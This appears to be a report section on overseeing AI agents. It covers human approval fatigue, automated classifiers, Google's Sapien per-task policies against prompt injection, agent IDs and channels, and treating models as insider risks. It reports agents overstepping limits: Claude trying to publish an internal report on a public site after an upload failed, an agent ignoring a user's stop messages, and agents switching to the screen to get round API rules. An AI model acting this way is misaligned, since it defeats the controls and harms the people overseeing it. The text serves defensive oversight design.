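The largest experiment on human approval of agents' actions used typed commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the testers' software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They also became less attentive over time, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

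An automated check by an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. By those figures, both checks together would have blocked 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. But its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of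 those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they did.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem to engage much more with one meaningful question than with many small ones. This suggests that the clinic's manager should approve the day's list of payments instead of every click.

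Experienced users appear to shift from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

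Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls on its public API had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. But the sample contained nearly a million calls, so 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. The estimates also rely on Claude's own classifications, and "involved in some way" could mean a person who approves everything.

Programmers do some of their oversight before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. The screen's advantage is mostly in live monitoring, where the evidence of missed errors is strongest.

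Most firms still depend heavily on people to oversee their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a test called READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 tasks a year, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a buyer could not predict from the accuracy scores.

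### Rules written for one task at a time

If people are poor at approving individual actions, software could do more of the checking. A fixed rule works for a narrow tool such as NYU's bot, which never has a reason to send money. Whether a general agent has a reason to send money depends on what its user has just asked for.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google in which a language model writes a new policy for every request before the agent starts. The model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then sets out which calls the agent may make, in what order and with what values. It reads no emails, web pages or invoices while writing the policy, so an attacker cannot influence the policy by planting text in them. An ordinary program then checks each call against the policy. For the Northgate payment, the policy would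 be roughly the three checks described above. If the agent breaks a rule, the program returns the reason and the agent can try again without asking the user for approval.

A policy like this might well have saved Summer Yue's email, because she had asked only for suggestions and the policy is stored outside the agent's memory.

To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controls the agent, then checked whether the policy would still allow any series of calls that achieves the attacker's aim. The table compares Sapien with a simpler system that only lists the tools allowed for each task.

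| Test | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 short tasks | 83 to 87% | 93 to 95% |
| Toolathlon, 108 longer tasks | 32% | 65% |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four AI models, while the Toolathlon figures come only from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sapien's advantage is greater on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task requires, and a list that allows "send money" allows it for any amount and any recipient.

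Most of the remaining attacks involved what the agent wrote. In one, the attacker wanted a summary of interview feedback to describe a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire". A rule can check that the agent saved the summary in the right place, but not whether the summary is accurate.

Agents were almost as useful with Sapien, completing one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. Some of the failures came from overly strict policies. One policy required the name in the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". The slowdown was a bigger drawback. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and on AgentDojo the system took 43 to 100 seconds to write a policy for tasks that often needed only a few steps. The clinic would not want to wait that long for every fax, but it could presumably reuse one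 policy for all of them, and Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar tasks.

Sapien has two limits that matter for agents in human roles. First, a vague request produces a loose policy. "Pay the Northgate invoice" allows one payment, but "handle my inbox" could justify almost anything, and a drop-in worker would get many such instructions. Second, the rules need tools with a clear purpose. Tiffany and colleagues explain that a payment command is easy to constrain because its effect is explicit, while a tool that runs any Python code is not. A click tool, whose only arguments are two coordinates, has the same problem. Sapien's results are therefore good evidence that firms can control general agents through well-designed APIs, but little evidence about agents that work through a screen. Generality alone is evidently less of an obstacle to oversight than generality combined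 with an untyped interface.

### The same rules on both routes

Many agents now use both APIs and the screen, so rules that cover only one of them leave a gap. Suppose the clinic's software rejects an API payment because the amount does not match the invoice. The agent could then open the bank's website and make the payment there to finish its task.

Agents look for other routes when one fails. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

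Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where suitable ones exist and the screen only when necessary, with the same rules and record-keeping for both. They warn that the screen otherwise becomes a way around the controls. They do not test this design.

To build it for the clinic, a developer would translate screen actions into the same terms as API calls. When the agent reaches the bank's confirmation page, the software would read the payee and amount, record them as a "send money" request and apply the usual rule. But the software could still misread the page, and somebody has to write the translation for each important page in each program, which reduces the saving that made the screen attractive.

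The clinic has easier options. It could block the bank's website and make the agent use the API for all payments. If the bank has no API, the agent could fill in the form and leave the manager to submit it. That takes the manager a few seconds per payment, which should work at ten payments a day, but at 400 it would become another approval that nobody reads.

### Identities and separate channels for agents

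A record of who did what also helps oversight, but human interfaces make it harder to keep because an agent's clicks look like a person's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for telling agents apart and holding someone responsible for them. An agent ID would identify one running agent and could include other information, such as which tools it may use. Identity binding would link that agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. The name of that person or company need not be public, as long as the right authorities can obtain it.

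Chan and colleagues think linking individual mouse clicks to an agent is probably not feasible, and suggest linking groups of actions instead. An office can already do much of this by giving the agent its own account.

They also propose agent channels, which would keep agents' traffic separate from other traffic. The clinic's bank could offer agents their own interface. If a malicious message began to spread between agents, the bank could shut that interface for an afternoon while human customers continued to use theirs. The bank could also set rules for the agent interface, such as a delay during which a customer can cancel a payment.

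The difficulty is getting agents to use the channel. In 2025, Chan and colleagues expected agents to prefer it because agents were bad at using human interfaces. But they warned that agents might improve, so encouraging the use of channels could be urgent. Agents have since become far better at using human interfaces, which gives them less reason to use the channel.

These proposals come without test results, and each has drawbacks. IDs reduce privacy, and anyone who steals one can impersonate the agent. Certificates can be misleading, and Chan and colleagues cite research which found that websites with privacy policies certified by the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. IDs are also of little use until banks and websites recognise them. A single firm can benefit sooner from an oversight layer, which flags doubtful actions and lets someone step in.

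### The agent as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), extends the comparison with staff to powerful employees. Companies already assume that an administrator with access to important systems could make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, so they limit the administrator's privileges and log what happens. Nadella wants them to treat AI models the same way, whether or not the models have bad intentions.

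The controls would be outside the model, where it cannot change them. No model would verify its own work. Every meaningful action would leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, and an authorised person could always pause or shut down a model mid-task.

Most of this is established security practice, and Sapien's results support the part about outside controls. Nadella offers no tests of the whole arrangement, and Microsoft sells products that carry out several parts of it. Checking one model's work with another adds a second AI bill, and detailed logs of a screen agent would contain pictures of patients' charts, which the clinic would have to protect.

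An ordinary conversation with an agent cannot provide a stop control, as Yue discovered when her messages had no effect. The clinic could stop it by disabling the agent's own account, though an agent working through screens might then leave a record half-finished.

A stop control therefore works best with a way to undo what the agent has already done. Chan and colleagues call this a rollback and note that banks already reverse some fraudulent payments. They warn that users may supervise their agents less if mistakes become easy to undo, leaving the bank to bear the cost, so a bank might offer rollbacks only to customers who pay for insurance. A rollback can't undo the disclosure once an agent has emailed a chart to a stranger, so the clinic would have to block that kind of action beforehand.
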